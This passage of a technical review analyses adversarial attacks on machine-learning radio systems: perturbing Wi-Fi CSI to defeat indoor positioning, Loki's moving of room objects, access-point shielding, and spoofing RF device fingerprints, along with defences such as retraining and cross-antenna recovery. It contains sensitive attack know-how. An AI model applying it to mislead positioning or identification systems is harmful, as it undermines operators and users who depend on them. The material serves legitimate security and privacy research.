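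Positioning is also much easier with simulated channels than with real ones. In *CSI-Based Multi-Antenna and Multi-Point Indoor Positioning Using Probability Fusion*, Gönültaş, Lei and colleagues (2020) generated QuaDRiGa channels for the positions of one of their indoor experiments. Their positioning network had a mean error of 0.9 centimetres on these channels, compared with several centimetres on real measurements. They called the simulated result unrepresentative because the simulation lacked real propagation conditions and hardware faults. A surrogate trained on such data may learn to use fine details that noise hides in real measurements. An attacker who followed its gradients would then make changes that hardly affect the target.

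### Would a more realistic simulator help?

A simulator can also trace radio paths through a model of the actual buildings. Manukyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitations of Ray-Tracing for Learning-Based RF Tasks in Urban Environments*, tried this in central Rome, using public map data and RSS measurements from 1,664 locations. They located each device by averaging the positions of the ten reference points with the most similar RSS values. With real reference measurements, the mean error was 118 metres. With simulated ones, it was 303 metres, or 227 metres after they tuned the antennas' heights and orientations.

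An outsider would probably get something closer to the 303-metre result, because the tuning relied on comparisons with real measurements. Even the base stations' positions were uncertain. Manukyan and colleagues could not find the stations at the listed positions in aerial images and had to search nearby rooftops by hand.

*On the Physical Plausibility and Distribution Alignment for Sim-to-Real RF Positioning* (Saribekyan, Manukyan and colleagues, 2026) applied neural networks to measurements from the same city. Even after calibration, the simulated signal strengths for a base station were typically off by about 31 decibels, more than a thousandfold in power. Simulated data was still a useful supplement. Training networks on it first and then on about two thousand real locations greatly reduced the mean error on surveyed streets, from 124 metres to 38 in the best case.

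Simulation helped less reliably on streets missing from the real training data. When Saribekyan and colleagues chose the training settings for performance on such streets, real data alone gave an error of 269 metres. Adding simulated data for the whole city raised the error to 335 metres in one version, but lowered it to 199 metres after they rescaled the simulated values using the mean and variance of the simulated data.

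These studies measured positioning accuracy and did not attack the networks. Papernot and colleagues found that an inaccurate surrogate can still produce attacks that transfer, so a surrogate trained in a poor simulator may still be useful. But the Rome results suggest that an attacker with even a modest real survey should combine it with simulated data. Huang and colleagues did not try this combination.

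### Indoors: a surrogate from the opposite access point

For the indoor test, Huang and colleagues used 50,000 CSI measurements from a robot driving around a 4.2 by 2.9 metre area. Two access points with four antennas each, on opposite sides of the area, had line of sight to the robot. The researchers trained the target network on measurements from the first access point and the surrogate on measurements from the second.

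| Attack | Mean error | Increase over random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 cm | |
| Random | about 63 cm | |
| Transfer | 65–66 cm | 2–3 cm |
| Pool | 65–66 cm | 2–3 cm |
| White-box | 68–69 cm | 5–6 cm |

The random attack, which requires no knowledge of the network or the channel, added about 55 centimetres to the clean error. The white-box attack added 60 or 61 centimetres, so the random attack caused about nine tenths as much damage. The transfer attack added more error than the random attack, by between a third and 60% of the difference between the random and white-box attacks.

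The surrogate therefore helped somewhat, but a user would barely notice the difference between 63 and 66 centimetres. Someone who only wants privacy has little reason to build a surrogate for this system.

Without using the current CSI, the pool attack did about as well as the transfer attack. When the pool came from the surrogate, knowing the CSI added almost nothing. When it came from the target, knowing only the target's parameters helped about as much as knowing only the CSI, and an attacker needed both to gain the full 5 or 6 centimetres.

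The transfer attack may be weak partly because, as Huang and colleagues describe it, the attacker computes the sequence from the CSI estimated at the target's receiver but uses a network trained at another receiver. A device near one access point is far from the other, so the surrogate would often misplace the device even before the attack.

The difference between receivers matters less for an untargeted attack than for a targeted one, because an untargeted attack only needs to predict how far each sequence moves the position estimate. In an empty, symmetrical room with identical access points facing each other, the view from one would match the view from the other after a half turn. The surrogate would report a position on the wrong side of the room, but it would predict the distance correctly. Furniture and uneven walls break this symmetry. A targeted attack also needs the direction, so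 the attacker would have to know how the two views correspond.

White-box knowledge adds so little partly because the attacker controls so few numbers. A sequence of eight complex samples contains 16 real numbers, but the power limit fixes one, and another, the overall phase, does not affect the features. For the remaining 14, following the gradient should do about $\sqrt{14}$, or 3.7, times as well as random choice, by the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. The actual ratio was 1.1. The argument assumes small changes, but these sequences alter the signal so much that the network's output no longer changes linearly.

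### Did the size of the room limit the error?

Indoors, the errors stopped growing once the sequence reached about eight samples. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the grid of possible positions, which keeps every estimate inside a small area. If they are right, the grid would also have limited the errors caused by the white-box attack, making the surrogate look better by comparison.

A simple calculation makes this explanation doubtful. Suppose a system ignores the signal and always answers with the centre of the area. For devices spread evenly over a rectangle with half-sides $a = 2.1$ and $b = 1.45$ metres and half-diagonal $d = \sqrt{a^2+b^2} \approx 2.55$ metres, the mean error is

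$$\frac{1}{3}\left[d + \frac{a^2}{2b}\ln\frac{b+d}{a} + \frac{b^2}{2a}\ln\frac{a+d}{b}\right] \approx 1.37\ \text{metres}$$

This is twice the error under the white-box attack. Guessing a random point in the room would give a larger mean error, about 1.9 metres, so the network must still have been getting useful information from the perturbed signals.

The test positions were probably not spread evenly. In the study that supplied the data, Gönültaş and colleagues describe test runs in which the robot followed a set shape, such as a rectangle. But even a rectangular path with half the area's length and width would be about 1 metre from the centre on average, well above 0.69 metres.

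A likelier explanation is that the sequence leaves some of the location information intact. It changes the signal in the same way at every antenna, so it preserves the differences between antennas, which reveal the direction the signal comes from. *CSI Obfuscation* supports this with a test of random 16-sample sequences in an industrial hall. The mean error of a classical method that calculates positions from arrival angles rose only from 1.18 to 1.48 metres, while that of a neural network on the same data rose from 0.12 to 3.21 metres.

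### The cost in data rate

The sequence keeps the phone's total power constant but spreads it unevenly over the subcarriers, which lowers the data rate. For a receiver with several antennas, the highest achievable rate per subcarrier is

$$R = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{k=1}^{W}\log_2\!\left(1 + |p_k|^2\,\frac{E_s}{N_0}\sum_n |h_{n,k}|^2\right)$$

where $W$ is the number of data subcarriers, $p_k$ the factor that the sequence applies to subcarrier $k$, $h_{n,k}$ the channel to antenna $n$, $E_s$ the power of the transmitted symbol and $N_0$ that of the noise. The logarithm rewards extra power less and less. If two subcarriers each have ten times as much signal as noise, the average rate is 3.46 bits. If the sequence moves power so that one has a ratio of 16 and the other 4, the average drops to 3.20.

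In the indoor test, a sequence of eight samples caused positioning errors of more than 50 centimetres and lowered the rate from about 3.27 to 3 bits per subcarrier, a loss of roughly 8%. Huang and colleagues consider this loss negligible and think users are unlikely to notice it, but they calculated the rate for a signal ten times as strong as the noise. A phone at the edge of coverage receives a weaker signal relative to the noise, and a sequence that weakens many of its subcarriers further might disconnect it.

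### Training on random sequences

The operator can prepare for such attacks by training the network on perturbed signals. Huang and colleagues applied random sequences to the measurements during training and kept the correct positions as labels. This method is simpler than the training in AdvLoc, which computes a new attack on the network as it learns. It also does not depend on which attack the user chooses, and it should prevent most of the damage, since random sequences caused most of it.

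They then ran the white-box attack on the retrained networks. In both settings, the networks withstood long sequences better than before retraining but were less accurate when there was no attack.

The choice of features also affected accuracy and robustness. One kind of feature compares the signal with shifted copies of itself across delays and antennas, which preserves information about phase differences. The other keeps only the strength of each echo. Outdoors, the network using echo strengths was slightly more accurate without an attack, but it performed badly under attack and was less robust than the network using phase differences. Indoors, the features with phase differences gave better accuracy without an attack, but echo strengths were more robust after retraining. An operator therefore needs to test both kinds at the site to know which is safer.

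Huang and colleagues did not report how the transfer and pool attacks performed against the retrained networks. A surrogate trained only on ordinary measurements might rely on details that the target no longer uses after retraining, and its attacks would then transfer even less well.

### Several receivers at once

Huang and colleagues expect their attacks to be less effective when an operator combines CSI from several access points, because each one receives the same perturbed signal at a different location. Gönültaş and colleagues describe such a system, in which each access point's network assigns a probability to every grid point. The system multiplies the probabilities from all access points, so a wrong position gets a high score only if every network gives it a high probability.

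To fool such a system, one sequence would have to push all the networks towards the same wrong place. The indoor transfer test suggests this is difficult. A sequence computed on one access point's network kept only about half its advantage over random sequences at the other access point, even though the test did not require the two errors to point in the same direction.

Extra receivers alone are not enough, however. The neural network in *CSI Obfuscation* combined four antenna arrays, and random sequences still raised its error more than twentyfold. The operator also has to use the fact that the sequence is the same at every antenna. The study's recovery method finds the pattern across subcarriers that the antennas have most in common and divides each antenna's CSI by it. This removes the sequence and anything else the antennas share, and the network is trained on the remaining CSI.

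| Antennas in use | No attack | Random sequence | Random sequence, after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four arrays of eight | 0.12 m | 3.21 m | 0.11 m |
| Two arrays of eight | 0.21 m | 6.39 m | 0.28 m |
| One array of eight | 0.27 m | 4.56 m | 0.61 m |
| One antenna at each of four sites | 0.34 m | 7.01 m | 0.57 m |

With all 32 antennas, the recovery method cancelled the attack completely. A single array of eight antennas reduced the error from 4.56 to 0.61 metres, so the operator may not need several receivers. The study tested only random sequences, but an optimised sequence is also the same at every antenna, so the method should remove it too. Better knowledge of the positioning network would then hardly help a user whose phone transmits from one antenna.

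An operator could also combine measurements over time, since a phone that stays in one place sends many packets. If the phone uses a new random sequence for each packet, the position estimates will scatter, and their average may be close to the true position. Reusing the same sequence would avoid this, but an operator who once learned the phone's true position could work out the sequence and undo its effect. Huang and colleagues score each measurement separately, and neither study tests these cases.

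Huang and colleagues suggest that a phone with several antennas could do better by steering its signal in chosen directions, though this would somewhat degrade the connection. The effect of the phone's changes would then differ between receivers. In *Privacy Preservation in MIMO-OFDM Localization Systems* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the phone chooses its beams so that an authorised base station can locate it as accurately as possible, while an unauthorised one's error cannot fall below a set level. The phone does not need a surrogate because the method uses theoretical limits on accuracy instead of a particular neural network.

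*Privacy-Preserving Localization via Transmit Antenna Selection and Permutation* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the transmitter change which antenna sends which training signal and share the arrangement only with the intended receiver. Without noise, an eavesdropper who does not know the arrangement is left with at least one group of possible directions, generally eight of them, and cannot tell which direction is correct. The analysis assumes a direct path and an eavesdropper with a single antenna, whereas the recovery method in *CSI Obfuscation* needs several antennas.

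## Moving an object in the room: Loki

The attackers in AdvLoc, FooLoc and the false-echo experiments changed a device's software or the signal it transmitted. *Loki*, by Han, Huang and colleagues, describes an attacker who instead enters a room where a Wi-Fi system locates other people's devices and moves an object already there, such as a vase or a chair, by at most 10 centimetres. The system still measures the CSI correctly, but the room has changed slightly since the system's network was trained.

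Such a change is harder to filter out than a false echo. The recovery method in *CSI Obfuscation* removes whatever pattern the receiving antennas share, but a moved vase changes the paths to each antenna differently. However, the attacker has far less control. A FooLoc attacker chooses 56 weights, while a Loki attacker chooses only the object's two new floor coordinates. The change also affects every device nearby.

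### Why a few centimetres can matter

A reflection reinforces the direct wave at the receiver if it has travelled a whole number of wavelengths further, and partly cancels it if the extra distance is half a wavelength more or less than that. (Reflection can also shift the phase, which changes where the waves reinforce or cancel but not how far apart those places are.) Wi-Fi wavelengths are about 12 centimetres at 2.4 gigahertz and 6 centimetres at 5 gigahertz.

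Suppose the transmitter and receiver are 2 metres apart, and a vase reflects the signal from a point halfway between them and 50 centimetres to one side. The reflected path is 2.236 metres long. Moving the vase 3.3 centimetres further from the direct path lengthens the reflected path by 3 centimetres, which is half a wavelength at 5 gigahertz. If the reflection is half as strong as the direct wave and started exactly in step with it, the combined amplitude falls from 1.5 to 0.5 times that of the direct wave, a drop of 9.5 decibels.

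The effect of moving an object depends on the direction of the move as well as the distance. Points with the same extra path length lie on an ellipse around the transmitter and receiver, and Fresnel zones are the bands between ellipses whose path lengths differ by half a wavelength. As an object moves across the bands, its reflection alternates between reinforcing and cancelling the direct signal. Moving it along an ellipse barely changes the length of the reflected path.

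The other sensitive area is the forward scattering region, where an object scatters waves onwards to the receiver and may partly block the direct path. Moving the object slightly sideways there can block or clear the strongest path. *DiffLoc* uses the same effect to find hidden Wi-Fi cameras, because an obstacle crossing the direct path weakens the signal in a distinctive pattern.

Han and colleagues tested both areas with one transmitter, one receiver and a vase half a metre across. Small moves of the vase changed the received signal markedly in each area. In a later test of object size, even the smallest object was the size of a piece of furniture, with a volume of 0.2 cubic metres.

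### From the object's position to the estimate

The attacker can't try every position in the real room without being noticed, so Loki searches in a digital copy. The copy's geometry comes from hand measurements or LiDAR, a laser scanner. Its material properties start as typical values from published tables and are then adjusted using CSI from the site.

A ray tracer calculates the CSI in this digital room. It sends out many rays from the transmitter, follows each one as it reflects, scatters or bends around edges, and keeps those that reach the receiver. In simplified form, the channel at frequency $f$ is the sum

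$$H(f) = \sum_i a_i\,e^{-j2\pi f\tau_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of path $i$ and $\tau_i$ is its travel time. Moving the vase changes the points where rays hit it, and with them the strengths and times.

If every step has a derivative, the attacker can work backwards from the position error to the vase. With $P$ for the object's position, $f$ now for the positioning network and $L$ for the error it makes, the chain rule gives

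$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\;\frac{\partial f}{\partial H}\;\frac{\partial H}{\partial P}$$

The middle factor depends on the network, and the last depends on the room. A white-box attacker gets the middle factor from the real network, while a black-box attacker gets it from a surrogate. Both get the last factor from the digital room, so knowing the network's parameters does not make up for a poor model of the furniture.

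Ordinary ray tracing doesn't always have a usable derivative. A ray that just misses the vase contributes fully, but if the vase moves a millimetre and blocks it, the ray contributes nothing. Loki replaces this switch with a smooth curve, so a path fades out as the object approaches. *RayLoc* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had already used differentiable ray tracing for positioning itself, which it treats as an inverse problem. Loki uses a custom tracer because the Sionna simulator did not support optimising an object's position.

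The search takes up to 20 gradient steps. A penalty pushes the object away from walls and other furniture, and a limit keeps it within 10 centimetres of where it started.

The gradient is convenient but not necessary for moving a single object. Simulating one transmitter and receiver takes about 374 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card. A circle with a radius of 10 centimetres contains about 314 points on a one-centimetre grid, so checking them all takes roughly two minutes. An exhaustive search would also have shown how close the gradient search came to the best position. With four objects, the same grid has nearly ten billion combinations, so a gradient becomes essential.

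### Making the attack survive a real room

The digital room is never exact. According to Han and colleagues, a LiDAR scan is accurate to within 2 centimetres, but a reflecting surface that is 2 centimetres out of place can change the length of a signal's path by up to 4 centimetres, which is two thirds of a wavelength at 5 gigahertz. A move meant to make signals cancel might then make them reinforce each other.

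Loki therefore looks for a position that works on average over several slightly different rooms. At each step it samples five variations of the object's position, the materials and the hardware's effect on the signal. It also adds real CSI noise recorded on site at different times of day. Leaving out any one kind of variation made the attack much weaker:

| Version of the attack | Median shift in the estimate |
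|---|---|
| All three kinds of variation | 3.89 m |
| Without hardware variation | 2.25 m |
| Without placement variation | 2.21 m |
| Without material variation | 1.89 m |

An attack tuned to the exact digital room should do best in that room, so these losses suggest that the test conditions differed from it enough to weaken the attack. Han and colleagues say the attack succeeded both in simulation and in real rooms, but they do not report the results separately. The table is the best available evidence on the gap between the two, and it shows that an attacker with a good model of the network can lose around half of the attack's effect by relying too heavily on the simulation.

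The method section describes the placement variation as a fraction of a wavelength, but the implementation section gives it as up to two wavelengths, which is at least 12 centimetres and more than the object may move. If the larger figure is right, the optimised position has to work even when the placement error is larger than the distance the attack moves the object. The attack could then hardly depend on an exact position, and it would be especially important to know how well an unoptimised move would work.

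### Results with the target's parameters

The researchers tested four positioning networks in four rooms, using ordinary Asus access points. CiFi, an earlier design from members of the AdvLoc team, classifies survey locations and averages them. AAR and DLoc use residual networks to output coordinates. SIABR combines a residual network with an LSTM, a network that processes its input as a sequence. The researchers attacked 100 randomly selected reference points.

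| Room | Size | Median shift, lowest of the four networks | Shift that counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting room | 3.53 by 2.85 m | more than 1.95 m | 1.5 m |
| Corridor | 31.14 by 2.65 m | more than 2.15 m | 2 m |
| Classroom | 9.46 by 7.8 m | more than 3.13 m | 2.5 m |
| Laboratory | 10.79 by 5.59 m | more than 3.62 m | 2.5 m |

On average, 84.5% of attacks succeeded. The shift, which the paper calls a "localization error", is the distance between the estimates before and after the attack, rather than the distance from the device's true position. If the system first places a device 1 metre too far east and then 1 metre too far west, the shift is 2 metres, although the error is still 1 metre. Han and colleagues do not report the error without an attack, so no one can convert the shifts into true errors. The error after an attack is at least the shift minus the original error,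 so it would still be large if the system was accurate before the attack.

Two random points in a room the size of the meeting room are 1.67 metres apart on average, so the attack moved the typical estimate there further than replacing it with a random point would have. The corridor is far longer, and a shift of just over 2 metres there leaves a device in the same part of the building.

The researchers compared Loki with random moves and with two search methods that do not use gradients, a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation. Loki reached 4.86 metres and clearly outperformed all three, but the paper shows the comparison only as curves. The random attack could place the object anywhere within a 20-centimetre range, which is the same as Loki's limit if it means 10 centimetres either way, but twice that limit if it means 20 centimetres in any direction. The researchers also did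 not run a control in which the object stayed in place and the system measured again, which would have shown how much of the shift came from ordinary noise.

Han and colleagues also aimed for chosen false locations with CiFi and report a success rate of 75.2%. They do not define success separately for this test, and their general definition counts any shift above the threshold, in any direction. The figure therefore can't be compared with FooLoc's targeted success rates, where success required the estimate to land near the chosen spot.

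### Results with a surrogate

In the black-box test, the researchers trained a surrogate, used it to choose a new position for the object, and physically moved the object there. They then measured the resulting CSI and gave it to the target network. The attack therefore had to transfer both from the digital room to the real one and from the surrogate to the target. FooLoc was tested on a similar pair of transfers, but in separate experiments.

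The default surrogate was a convolutional network with three residual blocks. For SIABR, the researchers also tried a surrogate with an added LSTM. Each white-box figure below is the defended result plus the reported reduction, both taken from the paper's tests of defences. Those tests may have used a different mix of rooms, so the percentages are approximate.

| Target | Surrogate | White-box shift | Surrogate shift | Share of white-box shift |
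|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiFi | convolutional | 3.95 m | 2.50 m | 63% |
| AAR | convolutional | 3.65 m | 2.51 m | 69% |
| DLoc | convolutional | 3.35 m | 2.13 m | 64% |
| SIABR | convolutional | 3.35 m | 1.87 m | 56% |
| SIABR | convolutional with LSTM | 3.35 m | more than 2.5 m | about 75% or more |

The success rate was above 60% for the first three targets and 44% for SIABR with the plain convolutional surrogate. The two SIABR results show the effect of the surrogate's architecture more clearly than AdvLoc could, because only the surrogate changed. Adding the LSTM increased the shift by at least a third. But an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture has little reason to add one, so 1.87 metres is a better estimate of the shift that attacker would achieve against SIABR.

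The test includes no random moves, so these shares don't measure how much of the white-box attack's advantage over random moves the surrogate kept. If random moves shifted DLoc's estimate by 1 metre, the surrogate would have kept 48% of that advantage, or 34% if they shifted it by 1.5 metres.

Random moves could do well here because the attacker chooses only two numbers. Suppose the estimate shifts in proportion to how far the object moves in one sensitive direction, such as straight across the Fresnel zones. Moving the object the full 10 centimetres in a random direction would then achieve, on average, $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the best possible shift. The convolutional surrogates achieved about the same. The real response is more complicated, since 10 centimetres can span more than one cycle of reinforcement and cancellation, and Loki did beat random moves when it had the target's parameters.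 But the black-box test did not include a comparison with random moves, so the surrogate's contribution remains unknown.

Another experiment suggests that much of the information useful to the attack comes from the room. Han and colleagues mapped how CSI strength changed with the position of a vase in an empty classroom, then drew Loki's path on the map. The path mostly followed the direction in which the CSI changed fastest. That direction depends on the positions of the transmitter, receiver and vase, and every network in the room receives the same altered signal. This would help explain why the attack transfers between such different network designs.

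It also raises the possibility that the attacker needs no surrogate. Someone with the digital room could look for the move that changes the CSI most. The researchers ran such a search to check that their gradients worked, but they did not test its effect on a positioning network. Loki's path sometimes departed from the steepest direction, so the network's gradient does influence the path.

### What the black-box attacker still knows

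Han and colleagues describe the black-box attacker as someone who can send inputs to the target and see its outputs, with no details of how it works inside. The attack they tested does not use those outputs. It does use a great deal of other information:

- the room's layout, from floor plans, photographs or a laser scan, including the furniture;
- the positions and orientations of the access points, and their antenna specifications;
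- CSI collected on site, to calibrate the materials and record noise;
- CSI labelled with positions, to train the surrogate;
- the position of the device under attack.

Han and colleagues do not say whether the surrogate and the target shared training data. If the data was shared, the attack was grey-box, and a surrogate trained on a separate survey might do worse. They consider the other items realistic because places that offer positioning are usually open to the public. A visitor could probably photograph a lobby, but scanning it and recording labelled CSI throughout would attract more attention than moving a vase.

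The ray tracer needs the device's position, because an object that lies across the Fresnel zones for one position may have little effect on another. When people move about, Loki searches for an object position that works on average over everywhere they might be. In tests on DLoc, moving one object caused a median tracking error of only 1.2 metres, which rose to 4.3 metres with four objects. An attacker would therefore have to move several objects to mislead the system about passers-by.

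Errors in the layout weaken the attack less than might be expected. Leaving books and backpacks out of the digital room, or adding ones that weren't there, made almost no difference. Mistakes about chairs and desktop computers reduced the median shift by about 0.66 metres, and mistakes about sofas and bookshelves reduced it by about 1.16 metres. People in an office move chairs every day, so changes made after the scan would probably weaken the attack somewhat.

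Everyday movement is also a problem for the operator. If small, aimless moves shifted the position estimates by metres, the system would be unreliable even without an attacker. A well-run system would need retraining or more varied training data to cope with such moves, and this might also make it more resistant to Loki than a network trained on one fixed arrangement.

### Shielding the access points instead

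Before Loki, Wang, Tao and colleagues (a different group from the AdvLoc team) published Phy-Adv (2024), an attack that also changes the surroundings. It places shields made of common materials around access points, which changes the RSS that a device measures. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) describes it as the first physical adversarial attack on deep-learning Wi-Fi fingerprinting. According to the survey, its designers used a differentiable simulation and a loss that accounts for physical attenuation, and the attack misled several network designs.

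If a shield can only weaken a signal, it gives the attacker less control than in the earlier corridor example. There, the weights were 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 metres per decibel, and the attacker could move the estimate 2.8 metres either way by raising or lowering each signal by 2 decibels. With shields that weaken signals by 2 decibels, covering the first, third and fourth access points moves the estimate 2.2 metres in one direction, and covering the second moves it 0.6 metres in the other. The attacker needs a model, or a surrogate, to know which access points to cover. Covering all four equally would still move the estimate 1.6 metres.

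Han and colleagues argue that people would notice Phy-Adv's shield around an access point, and that the attack works only on systems that use RSS, whereas most current systems have moved to CSI.

The first criticism is fair of the finished attack, since an enclosure around an access point is easier to notice than a vase moved 10 centimetres. However, preparing Loki is more conspicuous, because the attacker has to model the room and collect CSI there. An attacker using shields also needs some knowledge of the fingerprints, but can measure RSS with an ordinary phone.

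The claim about CSI is truer of research than of practice. Cominelli, Kosterhon and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of CSI Management*, wrote that CSI had emerged as the most powerful technique for indoor Wi-Fi positioning. But *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) still describes RSS-based Wi-Fi sensing as widely used, because it is simple and works with existing devices. Phy-Adv may be the more relevant attack against a system that uses RSS. Han and colleagues tested Loki only on networks that use CSI.

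Shields can alter CSI as well as RSS. A shield on one side of an access point weakens some paths more than others, which changes both the pattern and the strength of the CSI. A shield that weakened every path and frequency equally would only scale the CSI, and normalising the network's input would remove that effect. Loki outperformed Phy-Adv in the researchers' comparison, but they tested both attacks on CSI systems, for which Phy-Adv was not designed.

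Programmable reflecting surfaces could give an attacker finer control than furniture or shields. These panels change how they reflect radio waves on command. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* describes one attack, RIStealth, that used such a panel to hide moving people from a Wi-Fi intrusion detector. An attacker could adjust the panel as conditions changed, whereas Loki's attacker would have to go back and move the vase again. But the panel would be a new object in the room, which Loki's rules forbid because someone might notice it.

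## Surrogate attacks on other radio models: device identification, activity recognition and signal classification

In most of the positioning experiments, the surrogate differed from the target in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference weakened the attack. Experiments on other radio models have more often changed one thing at a time. These models identify transmitters, recognise human activities, detect busy channels or set transmit power, and most of them output classes instead of coordinates.

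### One perturbation for every packet

Small flaws in a transmitter's oscillator, mixer and amplifier slightly distort its signal, and a neural network can learn to identify the device from these distortions. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* tests attacks on such networks using LoRa, a low-power radio system for small devices such as sensors. The researchers recorded ten LoRa transmitters from two metres away and trained a convolutional network (CNN) and two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, which process the signal as a sequence. All three identified the transmitter correctly for more than 92% of packets.

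FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for each input, which is impractical for an attacker who has to interfere with someone else's packet during transmission. The researchers therefore also used a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to work on every packet. The algorithm starts with a zero perturbation and goes through a set of recorded packets. Whenever the current pattern fails to change the surrogate's prediction, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find a small addition that does, and adds it while keeping the total within the size limit. It stops once the pattern changes the prediction for a chosen share of the packets. FooLoc similarly fits one set of weights to many measurements, but only for a single spot.

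A universal perturbation is less effective than one made for a particular packet. At −40 decibels relative to the signal, white-box FGSM and PGD fooled both recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, almost every time. A white-box universal perturbation of the same size fooled the LSTM about 80% of the time and the GRU about 60%. Increasing the power raises the success rate only to about 90%, because a strong universal perturbation makes the network attribute every packet to the same one of the ten transmitters, which is correct for one packet in ten.

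The researchers then gave the attacker less knowledge. An attacker who knew the network's design but used separately collected packets from the same ten transmitters did almost as well as the white-box attacker. When the attacker also had to use a smaller network, the success rate fell, but it still reached 88.2% against the LSTM at −30 decibels. The smaller CNN had three convolutional layers instead of five, and the smaller recurrent networks had 128 units instead of 256 in their first layer.

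A further test paired each surrogate with each target. The table gives the share of packets that the full-size targets misidentified.

| Surrogate | CNN target | LSTM target | GRU target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size CNN | 90% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Smaller CNN | 52.3% | 86.1% | 74.5% |
| Full-size LSTM | 68.4% | 90% | 90% |
| Smaller LSTM | 78.5% | 90% | 90% |
| Full-size GRU | 78% | 90% | 90% |
| Smaller GRU | 86.8% | 90.1% | 90% |

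Transfer between the recurrent networks looks perfect, but these results are at the 90% ceiling, which could hide a difference between the surrogate and white-box attacks. The researchers attribute the weaker transfer between convolutional and recurrent networks to their different architectures. That does not explain why the smaller CNN did worse against the full-size CNN, which is the same type of network, than every recurrent surrogate did.

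In the last experiment, the attacker trained a surrogate on ten transmitters, and the target identified ten others. The attacker also had to detect each packet before interfering with it, which took the first two of its eight preamble symbols plus a delay of up to a millisecond. Since each symbol lasts about a millisecond, the perturbation missed between a quarter and three eighths of the preamble. With a GRU surrogate, the attack still made a CNN target misidentify 81.7% of packets at −18 decibels, compared with 0.4% under white noise of the same power. Measured against the 90% ceiling, the surrogate retained about nine tenths of the white-box advantage, whereas the transfer attack of Huang and colleagues retained between a third and 60%.

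The study's headline result of 81.7% came from one of three surrogates, and an attacker would not know in advance which one to use. The researchers added the perturbation on a computer, after the receiver's processing, so it never passed through a radio channel. The attacker used the same feature extraction and the same kind of receiver as the target, which makes this a grey-box attack, although the study calls it black-box.

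### Different architectures trained on the same data

Transfer was much weaker in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, which uses four public Wi-Fi CSI datasets. Two come from the NTU-Fi collection, recorded in a laboratory, and cover six activities and 14 people. The other two come from CSI-Bench, recorded in real homes and offices with many kinds of commercial device, and cover five activities and five people. The researchers trained five architectures on each dataset, from a fully connected network to a transformer. They generated perturbations with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and transferred them between every pair of architectures.

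The table gives the average success rates for untargeted attacks on activity recognition.

| Perturbation relative to signal | NTU-Fi, white-box | NTU-Fi, transfer | CSI-Bench, white-box | CSI-Bench, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 dB | 34.5% | 2.1% | 47.7% | 3.6% |
| −10 dB | 58.9% | 7.7% | 59.2% | 13.0% |
| −5 dB | 64.8% | 14.5% | 69.4% | 22.1% |

Even at −5 decibels, where the perturbation has 56% of the signal's amplitude, the transferred attacks succeeded less than a third as often as the white-box ones. The gap appeared even though the surrogate and target were trained on the same dataset, which an outside attacker would rarely have. The choice of attack may explain part of it. The white-box attack ran for 100 steps with five random restarts, while the transfer attack ran for only 30 steps, and the researchers did not try techniques such as surrogate ensembles. On image classifiers,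 such choices raised transfer rates from a few percent to more than 90%.

Transferred attacks on the networks that identify people succeeded less than 2% of the time, regardless of perturbation strength. The researchers conclude that identification is inherently harder to attack than activity recognition. But they tested only targeted attacks on identification and only untargeted attacks on activity recognition, so the difference could come from the attacker's goal. Targeted attacks also rarely transferred between image classifiers.

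The study also reports success rates of about 45% for universal perturbations of −10 decibels on activity recognition. It classes these attacks as black-box but describes no surrogate for them, so the results show that one perturbation can work on many inputs but not that it works on an unfamiliar network.

### Networks with continuous outputs

*Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2022) attacks a network that returns continuous values, as most positioning networks do. The network takes the coordinates of 20 phones, five for each of four base stations. It then decides how much power a station should use for each of its five phones. The attacker slightly alters the reported coordinates and succeeds if the powers for one station total more than its 500-milliwatt maximum.

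Manoj and colleagues trained two networks on the same data, a small one with about 7,000 parameters and a large one with about 202,000, and used each as a surrogate for attacking the other. The results below are for one of two transmission methods, with each coordinate changed by up to 30 centimetres.

| Target | Random change | White-box PGD | Transfer from the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | under 2% | 48% | under 10% |
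| Large network | about 15% | 96% | about 45% |

The attack on the large network retained about 37% of the white-box advantage over random changes, while the attack on the small network retained at most about 20%. For the other transmission method, attacks transferred to the large network only 20% to 30% of the time.

The difference between the networks has two possible explanations. The large network was more fragile under every kind of change, including random ones, so even a poorly aimed perturbation could do some damage. The small network may also have been a better surrogate, since Demontis and colleagues found that simpler surrogates tend to produce attacks that transfer better. An experiment with only two networks can't distinguish between these explanations, and Manoj and colleagues say more models are needed.

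The success rates also do not measure how far the outputs moved. Raising all the powers by the same factor improves every phone's signal relative to noise and interference, so the best allocation always uses the full 500 milliwatts at one or more stations. When the network's output is already close to this limit, a very small increase counts as a success. Success rates for positioning attacks have the same weakness when the error threshold is low.

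### Do digital attacks give an upper bound?

*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* changes the CSI on a computer, after the receiver has measured it. Its researchers call this a "strict mathematical upper bound" on what an attacker could do. Any radio attack works by changing the measured CSI, and an attacker who can write any values into the CSI could make the same change directly.

This argument holds for the best possible digital attack of a given size, but the study used a gradient search that may miss the best attack, and its results suggest that the search sometimes did. Against the fully connected network on the NTU-Fi activities, white-box attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, while attacks transferred from other networks succeeded 7.5% of the time. A white-box attacker could also have used the transferred perturbations, so unless the two tests measured success differently,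 the white-box search missed perturbations that work. The researchers rate this network as the most robust of the five, but some of that robustness may only reflect the search's failure to find working attacks.

A radio attacker may also be able to make larger changes than the study's maximum perturbation of −5 decibels. The random false echoes of Huang and colleagues keep the phone's transmit power constant, but the change they make to the complex CSI has, on average, about twice the power of the CSI itself (+3 decibels).

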